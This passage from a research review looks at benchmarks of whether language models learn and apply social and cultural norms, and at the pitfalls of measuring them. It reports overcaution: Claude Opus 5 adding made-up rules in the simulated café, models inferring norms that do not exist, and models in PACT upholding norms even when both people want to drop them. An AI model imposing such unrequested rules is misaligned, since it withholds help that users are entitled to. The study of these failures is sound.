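An agent could follow many of these norms by queueing where others queue and leaving where they leave, without knowing what the group forbids. To test for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. They all left through the same door if the norm was about how or when to move, and paused after every step if it was about doors, zones or seats. No agent received a red cross for not following the extra habit.

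GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbid using a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way and missed the rule about the door.

The model's stated beliefs are better evidence here than its scores, because an agent that copied everything could still get full marks. It would copy the behaviour that the norm requires, and copying the habit of pausing after each step breaks no rule. GPT-5.6 Sol never named this habit as the norm, so it was apparently using the red crosses to tell what mattered to the group. However, this control covers only one model and only norms it had already mastered. It may have relied more on copying for the norms it got wrong.

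### Learning from others and from mistakes

The stronger models became more accurate at stating the norm over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although they kept breaking it. Their accuracy rose most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's working rule was that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this rule without receiving a red cross. The model revised the rule only when it received a red cross itself. Human participants, by contrast, mostly said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

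The prompt's design may explain some of this difference. It reported the model's own violations in words but marked other agents' violations only with a cross in the picture. The model also had a record of only the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier ones with a violation, so the record never contained all 173 contradictory moves at once. Still, at that rate it would have contained about 30 of them at any one time, which should have been enough to make the model reconsider.

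Models also added rules of their own. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one episode, it correctly described how the queue bends but added that agents should keep out of certain areas. This form of over-sensitivity mostly doesn't show up in the main score, because an agent that takes a needless detour can still finish without a violation.

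Li and colleagues tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to do better. The most successful method trained it both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves. On norms that were not in the training data, this raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 0% to 13.7%. The model still hardly ever revised its beliefs after watching others.

### Habit or inability

Many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Claude Fable 5's failures in group chats look like habit, since a general hint corrected them. NormGym prompts the model to state the norm at every step, so the model already has this hint. Failures in NormGym are therefore better evidence that the model can't work out the norm, at least from the limited record it receives. Finding a pattern that appears two or three times in a short transcript is also much easier than working out an arbitrary rule from hundreds of moves.

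A habit is easier to correct, since a developer can add one sentence to the prompt. But that sentence could also make a model infer norms where there are none, as Claude Opus 5 did in the simulated café. Every chat in LoSoNA contains a norm, so the test cannot measure this risk. Adding chats in which members happen to respond alike a few times but would welcome any sensible reply would help.

A low score in these tests is not always a fault, because a model may also notice a local norm and have a good reason to ignore it. A colleague who asks about an education allowance probably wants the answer, whatever the custom of the chat. Someone sharing bad news may not want sarcasm from an assistant, even if their friends would offer it. Both teams that built the chat tests also warn that agents that fit in better could pick up harmful behaviour from a group or pass as human members of it.

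### What the simplified settings leave out

All three benchmarks test one norm at a time in a synthetic setting. Real groups have many norms, which can conflict or apply only to some members. For example, a manager may be able to joke about a deadline when a new employee cannot. The benchmarks also give much clearer evidence of a norm than real groups do. In the simulated café, every violation gets an immediate and accurate mark that everyone can see. In the chats with reactions, the judge found at least one sign of disapproval in over 99% of the chats where the model broke the norm. Real colleagues often say nothing or complain to each other later, and a newcomer may have to interpret silence that means nothing.

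The tests are short as well, while people often learn a group's norms over weeks. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, studied learning over several meetings. A model talks to a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia and tries to get something from them, such as a favour. The character agrees only if the model follows the relevant norms, which nobody explains. After each conversation, a model judge scores the tested model's social reputation. In one version, the tested model then writes down the norms it has inferred and receives these notes before later conversations.

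Memory generally helped the models follow the norms, both in English and across five languages. Notes written after a whole conversation sustained learning better than adjustments made at every turn, and they also helped in new situations. The main experiment is a fairly easy test of memory, because each situation occurs three times and the model always gets back its notes on that same situation. The norms are also documented customs, so a model may have learned some of them in training. Liu and colleagues tested only small open models (at most 8 billion parameters) as learners, so it is unclear how much frontier models would gain from such notes.

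## How far a measured gap can be trusted

Errors in measuring whether a model knows a norm, or whether it applies the norm, can make the gap between the two look larger or smaller than it is, and some can produce a gap where none exists. Testers can estimate or reduce most of these errors, usually by adding test items or paying people to label more answers.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about 100 norms and gets 76 right. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the norm, about half of its guesses will be right, so the 24 wrong answers imply another 24 that were right by luck. That leaves 52 norms the model knows. Suppose it follows 40 of those 52 and breaks the other 60. A tester who counts every correct answer as knowledge will find that the model broke 36 of 76 known norms, or 47%. Correcting for guessing lowers this to 12 of 52, or 23%.

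The correction assumes that every wrong answer is a failed guess, but some may come from false beliefs, such as that green hats are welcome presents in China. If 10 of the 24 wrong answers come from false beliefs, only 14 are failed guesses. The model then knows 62 norms and breaks 22 of them, or 35%.

The correction also assumes that guesses are right half the time. In a set of questions about taboos, the right answer may always be "no", so a model that leans towards "no" will do better than that. The result is very sensitive to this assumption:

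| Share of guesses that are right | Norms the model knows | Known norms it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| 50% | 52 | 12 (23%) |
| 60% | 40 | 0 |

If a model's guesses lean modestly towards the right answer, guessing could explain the whole gap. Questions whose right answer is "yes" help reveal such a lean.

Finally, a model can follow a norm by luck without knowing it. On CulShield, GPT-4o-mini broke about the same share of the taboos it recognised as of those it didn't. When the two shares are that close, removing the lucky guesses hardly changes the failure rate.

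Testers can also make guessing less likely to succeed. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) suggests letting models abstain and subtracting points for wrong answers. Testers can also repeat the question. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of guessing a five-option question correctly ten times out of ten at one in ten million. For a yes-or-no question, it is about one in a thousand. However, a model with a consistent bias toward one answer will give that answer every time, so repetition alone doesn't detect the bias.

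A better check is to ask the question in opposite forms, such as whether a green hat is an acceptable present and whether it would be an insult. Even this can miss some biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten frontier models moral dilemmas and varied the question (approve or oppose), the order of the options and the answer labels. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and, to a lesser extent, whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when the answers were "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels such as A and B it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed.

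Huang also had the models state their decisions in free text, and a second model sorted these answers into categories. Two sorting models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and the sorted answers fitted the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas well. A tester could ask about norms in the same way, which would also remove most of the advantage of guessing.

### Mistakes by the model judge

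A model judge can flag acceptable replies as violations and miss real violations, and the two kinds of mistake rarely cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that comes from work on imperfect medical tests. For violations of norms it is:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- **p** is the corrected estimate of the share of replies that break the norm.
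- **Observed** is the share that the judge flags.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real violations that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 40% of replies as breaking a norm, the corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. For example, if 100 of 300 replies break the norm, the judge flags 90 of those and 15% of the other 200, which is 30. The total is 120 flags, or 40% of the replies.

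With this judge, the raw figure is too high when the true violation rate is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%. This happens because the judge has more chances to miss a violation than to raise a false alarm when most replies are violations.

To estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of the replies. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 needs about 200 labelled examples for a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points, when the raw rate is 30% and the test is very large. Many tests of norms check fewer judgements than this.

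The correction could change how some published gaps look, such as the CultureLens gap between choosing advice and writing it. When Arif and colleagues checked their model judges, human annotators labelled 59.0% of answers "fits the norm", and the stricter judges labelled about 49% that way. The published percentages imply that one judge accepted 49 of the 62 answers that people accepted and 2 of the 43 that they rejected. This gives a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.95, where a positive is now an answer that fits the norm.

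When Llama 3.1 8B is told only the country, the formula raises its score for written advice from 58.2% to about 72%. The model chose the right behaviour in 75.6% of cases, so most of the gap between the two scores disappears. For Qwen 3.5 27B, the same calculation gives about 94%, higher than the 87.3% it scored when choosing. A model is unlikely to be better at writing suitable advice than at picking it out of two options, so probably either one error rate doesn't fit both models or the sample was too small to estimate the rate well.

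*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem. The denominator in the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When it is small, slight errors in the estimates have a large effect on the result. It can also differ between the models being tested. On biology exam questions, one judge's value was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's.

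Applying the same correction to both models can reverse which one seems better, so Fiedler recommends checking the judge on every model in a comparison. Tests of norms should probably also check the judge separately with and without cues, because a judge that scores blunt replies accurately may be less accurate on a cautious reply that mentions the norm and then breaks it.

### How well judges recognise cultural mistakes

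*CURE* (2025), a test of cultural understanding, found that a model judge agreed with people about whether responses were correct almost as closely as people agreed with each other. On 400 responses, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79 between the judge and people and 0.82 among people. This is encouraging, but about a third of the 78 cases of strong disagreement involved norms that conflicted in an ambiguous way, the cases where a test of norm application most needs a reliable judge.

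Judges do much worse when nobody tells them what to look for. *JuICE* (2026) tested them on finding cultural and linguistic mistakes in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh had confirmed 7,470 mistakes in these texts. One story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals.

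The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51. No judge found more than 48% of the mistakes that human annotators spotted. The judges were worst at detecting when a response left out essential cultural context, and even the strongest caught only 19% to 31% of these omissions.

This task is harder than the one most judges have in tests of norms. In CultureLens, for example, the judge receives the documented norm and only has to compare the advice with it. The *JuICE* scores are more relevant to tests in which a judge is asked in general terms whether a reply is culturally appropriate.

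Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which covers riddles rather than norms, two judges shared about two thirds of their errors and rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. If the reference answer is a refusal, a judge that makes similar errors on norms might fail a reply that warns the user and then offers to write the card.

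A judge's accuracy can also vary between communities. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five judges' scores for AI-written stories with those given by representatives of five African communities. The correlations between the two were at least 0.82 for the Luo but at most 0.40 for the AmaXhosa. The judges scored stories for the Xichangana community 35 to 45 points higher than its representatives did, although those representatives also disagreed among themselves. A judge checked in one country therefore needs to be checked again before it is used in another.

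A simple percentage of agreement can hide a judge's errors. If 95% of replies are acceptable, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time and catch no violations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement between judges was inflated in this way, and that it was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids the problem.

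### Matching the question to the task

Even with perfect scoring, a gap may reflect differences between the question and the task. If the question is about giving clocks in China and the task involves a green hat, a model could pass one and fail the other because it knows only one taboo. The task may also be harder for reasons unrelated to norms. In NormAct, for example, models often failed to use the crosswalk even when the prompt told them to.

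Testers also widen the gap if they keep only the hard tasks, as with CulShield's trap requests, but don't select the questions for difficulty.

Matched items reduce these problems by keeping the norm, the people and the details the same while changing what the model has to do. A matched set for the green hat might look like this:

| Version | What the user asks for | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
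| Question | Whether the hat is a suitable present for this Chinese man | Norm knowledge |
| Task | A card to go with the hat | Norm application |
| Task with the norm stated | The same card, with a note on what the hat means | Whether the model can do the task well once it has the norm |
| Harmless task | A card to go with the hat for a Saudi friend | Over-sensitivity |

Each version needs a fresh conversation, because the question would otherwise act as a cue for the card. PrivacyLens is close to this design because its questions and messages use the same records, but it has no harmless cases.

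### Different wordings and repeated runs

A model's answer can change with the wording of a prompt, and sometimes even when the prompt stays the same. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found large shifts in answers to survey questions when the options were reversed or when models had to reply with a number instead of an option's full text, though neither change affects what the question means.

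Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separated the effects of wording and chance. They gave twelve models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as trust and national pride. For each question, they ran one prompt ten times and also tried 30 versions that differed in tone and in how they described the imagined respondent. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

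noise-to-signal = (spread across runs + spread across wordings) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that a single model's answers vary more than the models differ from each other. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%) and reached 5.56. Changing only the tone moved one model about as far on a map of world cultures as some countries are from each other.

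The ratio is a limited measure of reliability. It can be high because the models all give similar answers, which makes the denominator small. Adding the two spreads also gives a deliberately cautious estimate of the noise. The study is good evidence that a single prompt is unreliable for comparing models' values. But because its questions ask for values and have no wrong answers, it doesn't show how often a paraphrase would turn a correct answer about a norm into a wrong one.

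A tester can count a norm as known only if the model answers correctly across several wordings. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge, similarly counts a fact as known if the model scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased.

Measuring behaviour requires the same care, because the size of the gap depends on how testers count violations. If a model breaks a norm in 20% of runs, the chance that it does so at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A tester who counts a norm as broken if the model violates it at least once in five runs will therefore get a much larger gap than one who reports the average rate. Both figures can be useful, but they measure different things, so a comparison between models has to use the same rule for all of them.

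Repeating a test also doesn't make up for covering only a few norms. Huang made 1.35 million model calls but based the margins of error on the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. Likewise, thousands of replies about the green hat taboo are little evidence of how a model handles other taboos.

### Cases where the behaviour is acceptable

A model that objects to everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only violations. Every test therefore also needs cases in which the behaviour is acceptable, and these must be of the same kind as the violations. CulShield's control questions don't meet this requirement because they are all direct.

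Suppose a model objects to 90% of requests that break a norm and to 85% of similar requests that don't. Its violation rate is 10%, but it barely distinguishes between the two kinds of request. Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives a score of 5 points. A model that objects to 70% of the first kind and 10% of the second would score 60 points, although it breaks more norms. A tester should still report both percentages, because a missed taboo and a needless warning don't do the same harm.

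Tests that state a norm in the prompt need a further control, such as the contradictory norms in CultureLens.

### What people do on the same tasks

People also break norms they know. Someone who could explain the green hat taboo might still forget it when choosing a present in a hurry. If a model breaks 23% of the norms it knows and people break 20% under the same conditions, the model's failures are probably much like ordinary human lapses, whereas a human rate of 3% would suggest a weakness more distinctive to the model. There appear to be no human figures for paired tests such as CulShield.

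A fair human baseline would give people the same requests as the model and have the same judge score the messages they write. People should write the messages before answering the direct question about the norm, or the question will remind them of it. They should also come from the community in question or know it well, since otherwise they may fail because they don't know the norm.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, covers many of the details that a human baseline needs. It requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. If a test has no human baseline, the developers have to explain why. The same rules would suit tests of social norms.

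A human baseline shows how hard the task is, and it can reveal bad test items if people who know the norm regularly fail them. It is not necessarily a target, because a developer may reasonably expect an assistant to remember a taboo that a busy person would forget.

### Free-text answers to Danish dilemmas

Comparing people's and models' written answers is difficult because two good answers can use entirely different words. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) compares the solutions the answers recommend. Its 3,023 dilemmas come from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme in which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one dilemma, a woman finds out that her partner Finn goes for walks with his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked.

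Each tested model receives the dilemma and a request for advice, with no sign that this is a test. A language model then extracts the solutions from the panel's discussion and from the tested model's answer, and marks each as advised or not advised. Another model matches solutions that involve the same actions, conditions and people. If the panel and the tested model both advise the woman to tell Finn how she feels, they agree. If the tested model advises her to ask Finn to stop the walks and the panel advises against this, the solutions match but they disagree.

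Kostiuk and colleagues calculate two scores:

- **Stated agreement** is the number of matched solutions with the same verdict, divided by the total number of solutions on both sides.
- **Explicit agreement** is the number of matched solutions with the same verdict, divided by the number of matched solutions.

For example, suppose the panel discusses four solutions and the model discusses six. Three of them match, and the panel and the model give the same verdict on two of those three. Stated agreement is 2/10, or 20%, and explicit agreement is 2/3, or 67%.

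Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small open model, averaged 0.568 across the two scores. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed at about 0.52, too close to rank, and the Danish model Odin Large averaged 0.484. These averages understate agreement because stated agreement divides the number of matches by the total number of solutions in both lists. If each solution has one match, two identical lists of five would score only 5/10 on stated agreement, for an average of 0.75.

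The ranking may also depend on style. Mistral Small gave shorter and vaguer advice than the larger Mistral model, and a long list of specific suggestions lowers stated agreement even if every suggestion is acceptable. A model doesn't break a norm by recommending something the panel didn't think of. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since its members are public figures talking on an entertainment programme and may avoid unpopular opinions.

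The automatic steps add some error. Annotators found mistakes in 4.2% of 1,095 matching decisions and problems, often missing information, in 74 of 300 extracted dilemmas. The researchers did not check whether the final scores correspond to people's own judgements of agreement.

The method can compare one group of people with another, but the ranking includes only models. Without a human score, it is hard to tell whether 0.568 is low, because two groups of Danes might also give different advice. Giving the same dilemmas to a second panel and scoring its advice against the first panel's would provide that human score.

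## Which community's norms a model is following

Advice that matches a Danish radio panel may reflect Danish norms, or norms that Danes share with much of Europe. To find out whose norms a model is following, a tester has to compare its output with several communities. The tester also has to decide which of three questions the comparison is meant to answer:

| Question | What the prompt contains | What the output is compared with |
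|---|---|---|
| What does the model take each community's norms to be? | A named community and a request for its view | That community's own ratings |
| Whose norms does the model use by default? | The same request with no community named | The ratings of every community measured |
| Whose norms does the model follow when it acts? | A task that a norm affects | What each community's norm requires |

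The norms a model states, assumes by default, and acts on can differ. A model may correctly state that guests in Japan take off their shoes at the door. If asked to rate wearing shoes in a friend's home, with no country named, it may give a rating that matches American opinion. When writing a packing list for a week with a family in Osaka, it may recommend tall lace-up boots, even though they are slow to take off.

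### What models estimate for 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) is the largest test of what models believe each community's norms are. It uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, such as a party. The researchers gave four models a society and a scenario and asked them to estimate the average rating in that society.

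A model can get the differences between societies wrong in two ways. Suppose three societies rate kissing in a park −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 has the societies in the right order but makes them look half as different as they are. A model that estimates +0.5, 0 and −0.5 has the size of the differences equally wrong, and the order backwards as well. The researchers measured size by dividing the spread (standard deviation) of a model's estimates across societies by the spread in the survey. They measured order by the correlation between the two:

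| Model | Estimated spread as a share of the surveyed spread | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

In all four models' estimates, societies differed less than half as much as they did in the survey. Some of the survey's spread between societies is sampling noise, but even with that noise removed, the models' spread is only 47% to 54% of the survey's. Within a single society, the models' estimates for the 150 scenarios were 33% to 58% more spread out than people's ratings, so avoiding extreme numbers doesn't explain the small differences between societies.

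The estimates and the ratings correlated weakly across societies, but at 0.83 to 0.87 within an average society. A model can do well on one country by knowing what nearly everyone thinks, for instance that laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. The accurate predictions of American ratings in the study by Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that models know which norms are distinctively American.

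The models generally did better on behaviours that people object to as vulgar. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed this pattern in GPT-5, then registered it as a prediction and confirmed it in the other three models. They suggest that people write more explicitly about how societies differ on vulgar behaviours. For example, a travel guide will warn couples about kissing in public but is unlikely to discuss reading newspapers. With only 15 behaviours, other explanations are possible.

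Estimates were also more accurate for more developed societies. Most of this trend disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's ratings were and how much they varied between scenarios. The researchers also measured how well the models captured each society's departures from the world average. All four models did best in Asia, capturing 26% to 44% of the departures, compared with 18% to 29% in the West.

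The survey is an imperfect standard because it used convenience samples, and students made up 70% of respondents in the average society. On three questions about values, its country averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. The results also don't show whether the models lack knowledge of these societies or have knowledge that the prompts failed to draw out.

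### Measuring the distance to each community

To find a model's default norms, a tester can ask it to rate scenarios without naming a community, then calculate how far its ratings are from each community's:

distance from community c = average over scenarios of |model's rating − c's average rating|

Suppose communities X and Y and a model each rate three scenarios from 0 to 9:

| Scenario | X | Y | Model | Difference from X | Difference from Y |
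|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.67 | 2 |

The model is closer to X. Scenario C doesn't affect this conclusion, because X and Y agree on it, so any rating would be equally far from both. If the tester added seven more scenarios on which the model and both communities agreed, the distances would shrink to 0.2 and 0.6, and the model would seem to fit both communities well. The tester should therefore choose scenarios on which the communities disagree. Some large disagreements in a survey are due to chance, so it is safer to pick the scenarios using half of the respondents and calculate the distances using the other half.

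The distance also depends on how a model uses the scale. A model that rates everything a point too low will look closer to a strict community, even if it ranks behaviours in the same order as a lenient community. Subtracting the model's and each community's average rating before comparing them corrects this, but also removes any real difference in strictness. Reporting the distance with and without this adjustment shows whether it changes the result.

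### The default resembles a model's own picture of America

Eriksson and colleagues applied this method by asking the four models to rate all 150 scenarios with no society named. They then compared these default ratings with each model's ratings for the 90 named societies. The default was closest to the United States for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was closest to Australia, 0.16 points away, followed by the United States at 0.17. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

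When the researchers ranked the 90 sets of estimates by how typical they were, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so being treated as an average country doesn't explain why it came first.

When the models' defaults were compared with real people's survey ratings instead, the United States was only between the 4th and the 24th closest society. So the defaults resemble the models' estimates of American ratings more than the ratings American respondents gave. This is possible because the models' errors are large compared with the differences they estimate between societies. Their estimates for a named society were off by about 0.7 to 0.9 points on average, but their ratings for a typical society were only about 0.2 points from their average for all 90. Anyone who claims that a model "defaults to American norms" should therefore specify whether they mean American opinion or the model's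 estimate of it.

The default can also vary by subject. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), models produced metaphors for several concepts, with and without a culture named. When no culture was named, their metaphors for time, death and freedom were significantly closer to the American ones than to those of at least some other cultures, but this was not true for family. A tester who used only scenarios about family life might therefore miss a strong American default in scenarios about punctuality.

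### Changing the language of the prompt

The language of a prompt may affect which community's norms a model follows. A tester can check this by translating a prompt that names no country and seeing whether the model's answers become closest to a different community's norms. If the model's default moves from United States norms towards Turkish norms when the prompt is in Turkish, the language is affecting which norms it follows.

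Earlier findings are mixed on whether the language of a prompt changes a model's cultural leanings. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) cites studies in which prompts in other languages shifted the leanings of Western models. But Nguyen and Ahmad cite work by Naous and colleagues (2024) in which even models built for Arabic defaulted to a Western framing when prompted in Arabic. In CulShield, the language of a request affected how often models broke taboos, but this effect did not always match the models' knowledge of the taboos.

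The 90-society study tested whether a local language helps when the prompt does name the society. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers replaced the English prompts with translations into a language used in that society's survey. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The models' answers also differed more between societies, which closed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model.

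Larger differences between a model's estimates for different countries are not necessarily more accurate, however. In a further experiment, the researchers asked models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language. Using these languages instead of English nearly doubled the spread in Claude Opus 4.6's estimates, from 41% to 80% of the surveyed spread, but the estimates followed the real differences between the countries no more closely than before. Each language may simply have shifted how the model used the scale. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the real differences slightly better, though the gains were too small to be certain, and GPT-5 did slightly worse.

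A prompt's language also can't identify a single community when several share that language. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire but gave different ratings. None of the models reproduced those differences, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

Translation also has a practical drawback as a remedy for a Western default. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) points out that the user chooses the language, so a developer can't rely on translation. An Indonesian who writes to an assistant in English would still get the default. The paper favours cultural prompting, which means giving the model an instruction that names the culture, but the developer then has to know which culture to name.

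### The same comparison on behaviour

The distance method works on behaviour if the tester finds tasks in which two communities' norms require different things. Suppose a user asks for a schedule for a birthday party, and the norm in community X is to open presents at the party, while in community Y it is to open them after the guests leave. The tester scores the schedule 1 if the host opens the presents at the party and 0 if the host opens them afterwards. On the same scale, X's norm scores 1 and Y's scores 0. The average absolute difference between the model's scores and a community's is the share of tasks in which the model departs from that community's norm. If the model follows X in eight tasks out of ten and Y in the other two, its distance is 0.2 from X and 0.8 from Y. A schedule that never mentions presents fits neither norm, so the tester should count such cases separately.

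In CultureLens, Arif and colleagues found that when the prompt named no country, models' written advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of the other 70 countries. The difference was 22 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the country reduced it to 7 to 9 points.

CultureLens does not isolate a model's defaults, because it uses different situations for each country and those for English-speaking countries may be easier. But naming the country changes only what the model knows about the setting, so the large drop suggests that most of the difference came from models defaulting to the norms of English-speaking countries.

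*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) takes a similar approach to values. It scores models' advice on personal dilemmas for collectivism, then compares the scores with World Values Survey data for the same ten countries. The paper uses advice rather than questionnaires because a model may recognise a questionnaire as a test of its values and answer differently from how it ordinarily behaves.

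### Why the closest community need not be the source

A model whose ratings are closest to those of Americans did not necessarily learn its norms from American text. Researchers can compare the model only with communities that somebody has surveyed, and several of those may have similar norms. A model trained on a mixture of sources can also end up close to a community that contributed little to the mixture. If half of the training text came from people who rate a behaviour 2 and half from people who rate it 8, the model might rate it 5 and match a third community that wrote none of the text. The raters and guidelines that developers use in later training may also shift a model's norms.

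A developer's country is also a poor guide to which community's norms a model follows. Nguyen and Ahmad placed models on a map with two axes, one running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. All ten models they could place, including four from China, fell in the self-expressive half. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, was about 0.8 units from GPT-4o but 4.8 units from Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same developer and generation. National origin can't explain the distance between the two Qwen models, but the smaller one may answer such questions less coherently. The only model built for Arabic refused some of the questions, so they couldn't place it on the map.

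*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise reports that American values persist in Chinese models, but it cites an earlier comparison in which Chinese models expressed collectivist values and American models expressed individualist ones. These studies measure values rather than norms, and different questionnaires may explain some of the disagreement.

To identify a source, researchers would have to change the training. They could train two copies of a small model on the same text, but with less text from a particular country for one copy, and then check whether that copy's default moves away from the country's ratings.

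### When a preference conflicts with a norm

A model that knows which community's norm applies must still decide whether to enforce it, because the people involved may not want to follow it. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) introduce PACT, a test that sets a cultural norm against a personal preference. For example, a guest in Japan would rather keep their shoes on, and the model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference, neither of which is automatically correct.

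The norms come from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference to go against each one. By varying the age, gender and country of the two people, the researchers produced 318,720 versions. They also varied who wanted what. The table shows how often a group of larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, allowed the preference:

| The person acting | The other person | Preference allowed |
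|---|---|---|
| Prefers to depart from the norm | Wants the norm | 1.9% |
| Wants the norm | Prefers to depart from it | 8.7% |
| Prefers to depart from the norm | Prefers to depart from it | 26.2% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where these models upheld the norm about three times out of four even though both people would rather drop it. One of the norms is that guests in India wait for the host before they start eating. If the guest and the host both want the guest to eat while the food is hot, advice to wait serves neither of them. There can still be reasons to wait, such as an older relative at the table who expects it. In Bicchieri's account, a norm rests on the expectations of a whole population, so two people can't abolish it, though they can agree that neither will mind if it's broken.

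How much a preference mattered also had little effect on whether the models allowed it. On average, the smaller models in the main comparison allowed 24.4% of minor preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, and 23.5% of serious ones, such as those about health, diet or privacy. Most people, by contrast, would more readily excuse a guest who can't eat a dish than one who finds it inconvenient to wait. The researchers sorted the preferences by keyword, so some are probably in the wrong group.

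Models differed widely in how many preferences they allowed. In one comparison, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B allowed about a third, while Mistral 7B allowed fewer than 1%. Llama allowed more than 74% in another of the paper's comparisons, so the contrast between permissive and strict models is more reliable than the exact rates. Training models to follow instructions made Llama and Qwen more permissive but made Mistral and DeepSeek stricter, which is further evidence that later training can change how a model treats norms.

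### Guests from the same, nearby and distant countries

In PACT, the setting is always the other person's country, and the person acting comes from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one. Models were strictest with people from the same country. The share of preferences they allowed ranged from 12.2% to 16.7% across the three groups.

Giving foreigners more leeway is reasonable in some respects, since hosts often forgive a visitor who doesn't know the custom. But a visitor who asks an assistant for advice may be asking because they want to follow the custom, and a model that tells them to do as they please could leave them worse prepared than a local.

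The country where the scene takes place had a larger effect, with rates from 2.7% to 35.2%. Models allowed more preferences in Western and Latin American settings than in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Llama was most permissive about Australia, Brazil and New Zealand and strictest about Bangladesh, South Sudan and Pakistan. Some societies do enforce norms more strictly than others, so part of this pattern could be accurate. It could also come from stereotypes in the training text or from the norms chosen for each country, since a country whose entries are mostly about religious ritual will look stricter than one whose entries are about tipping.

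### What people chose

Borah and colleagues put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in five countries. Each participant said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the personal preference over the norm:

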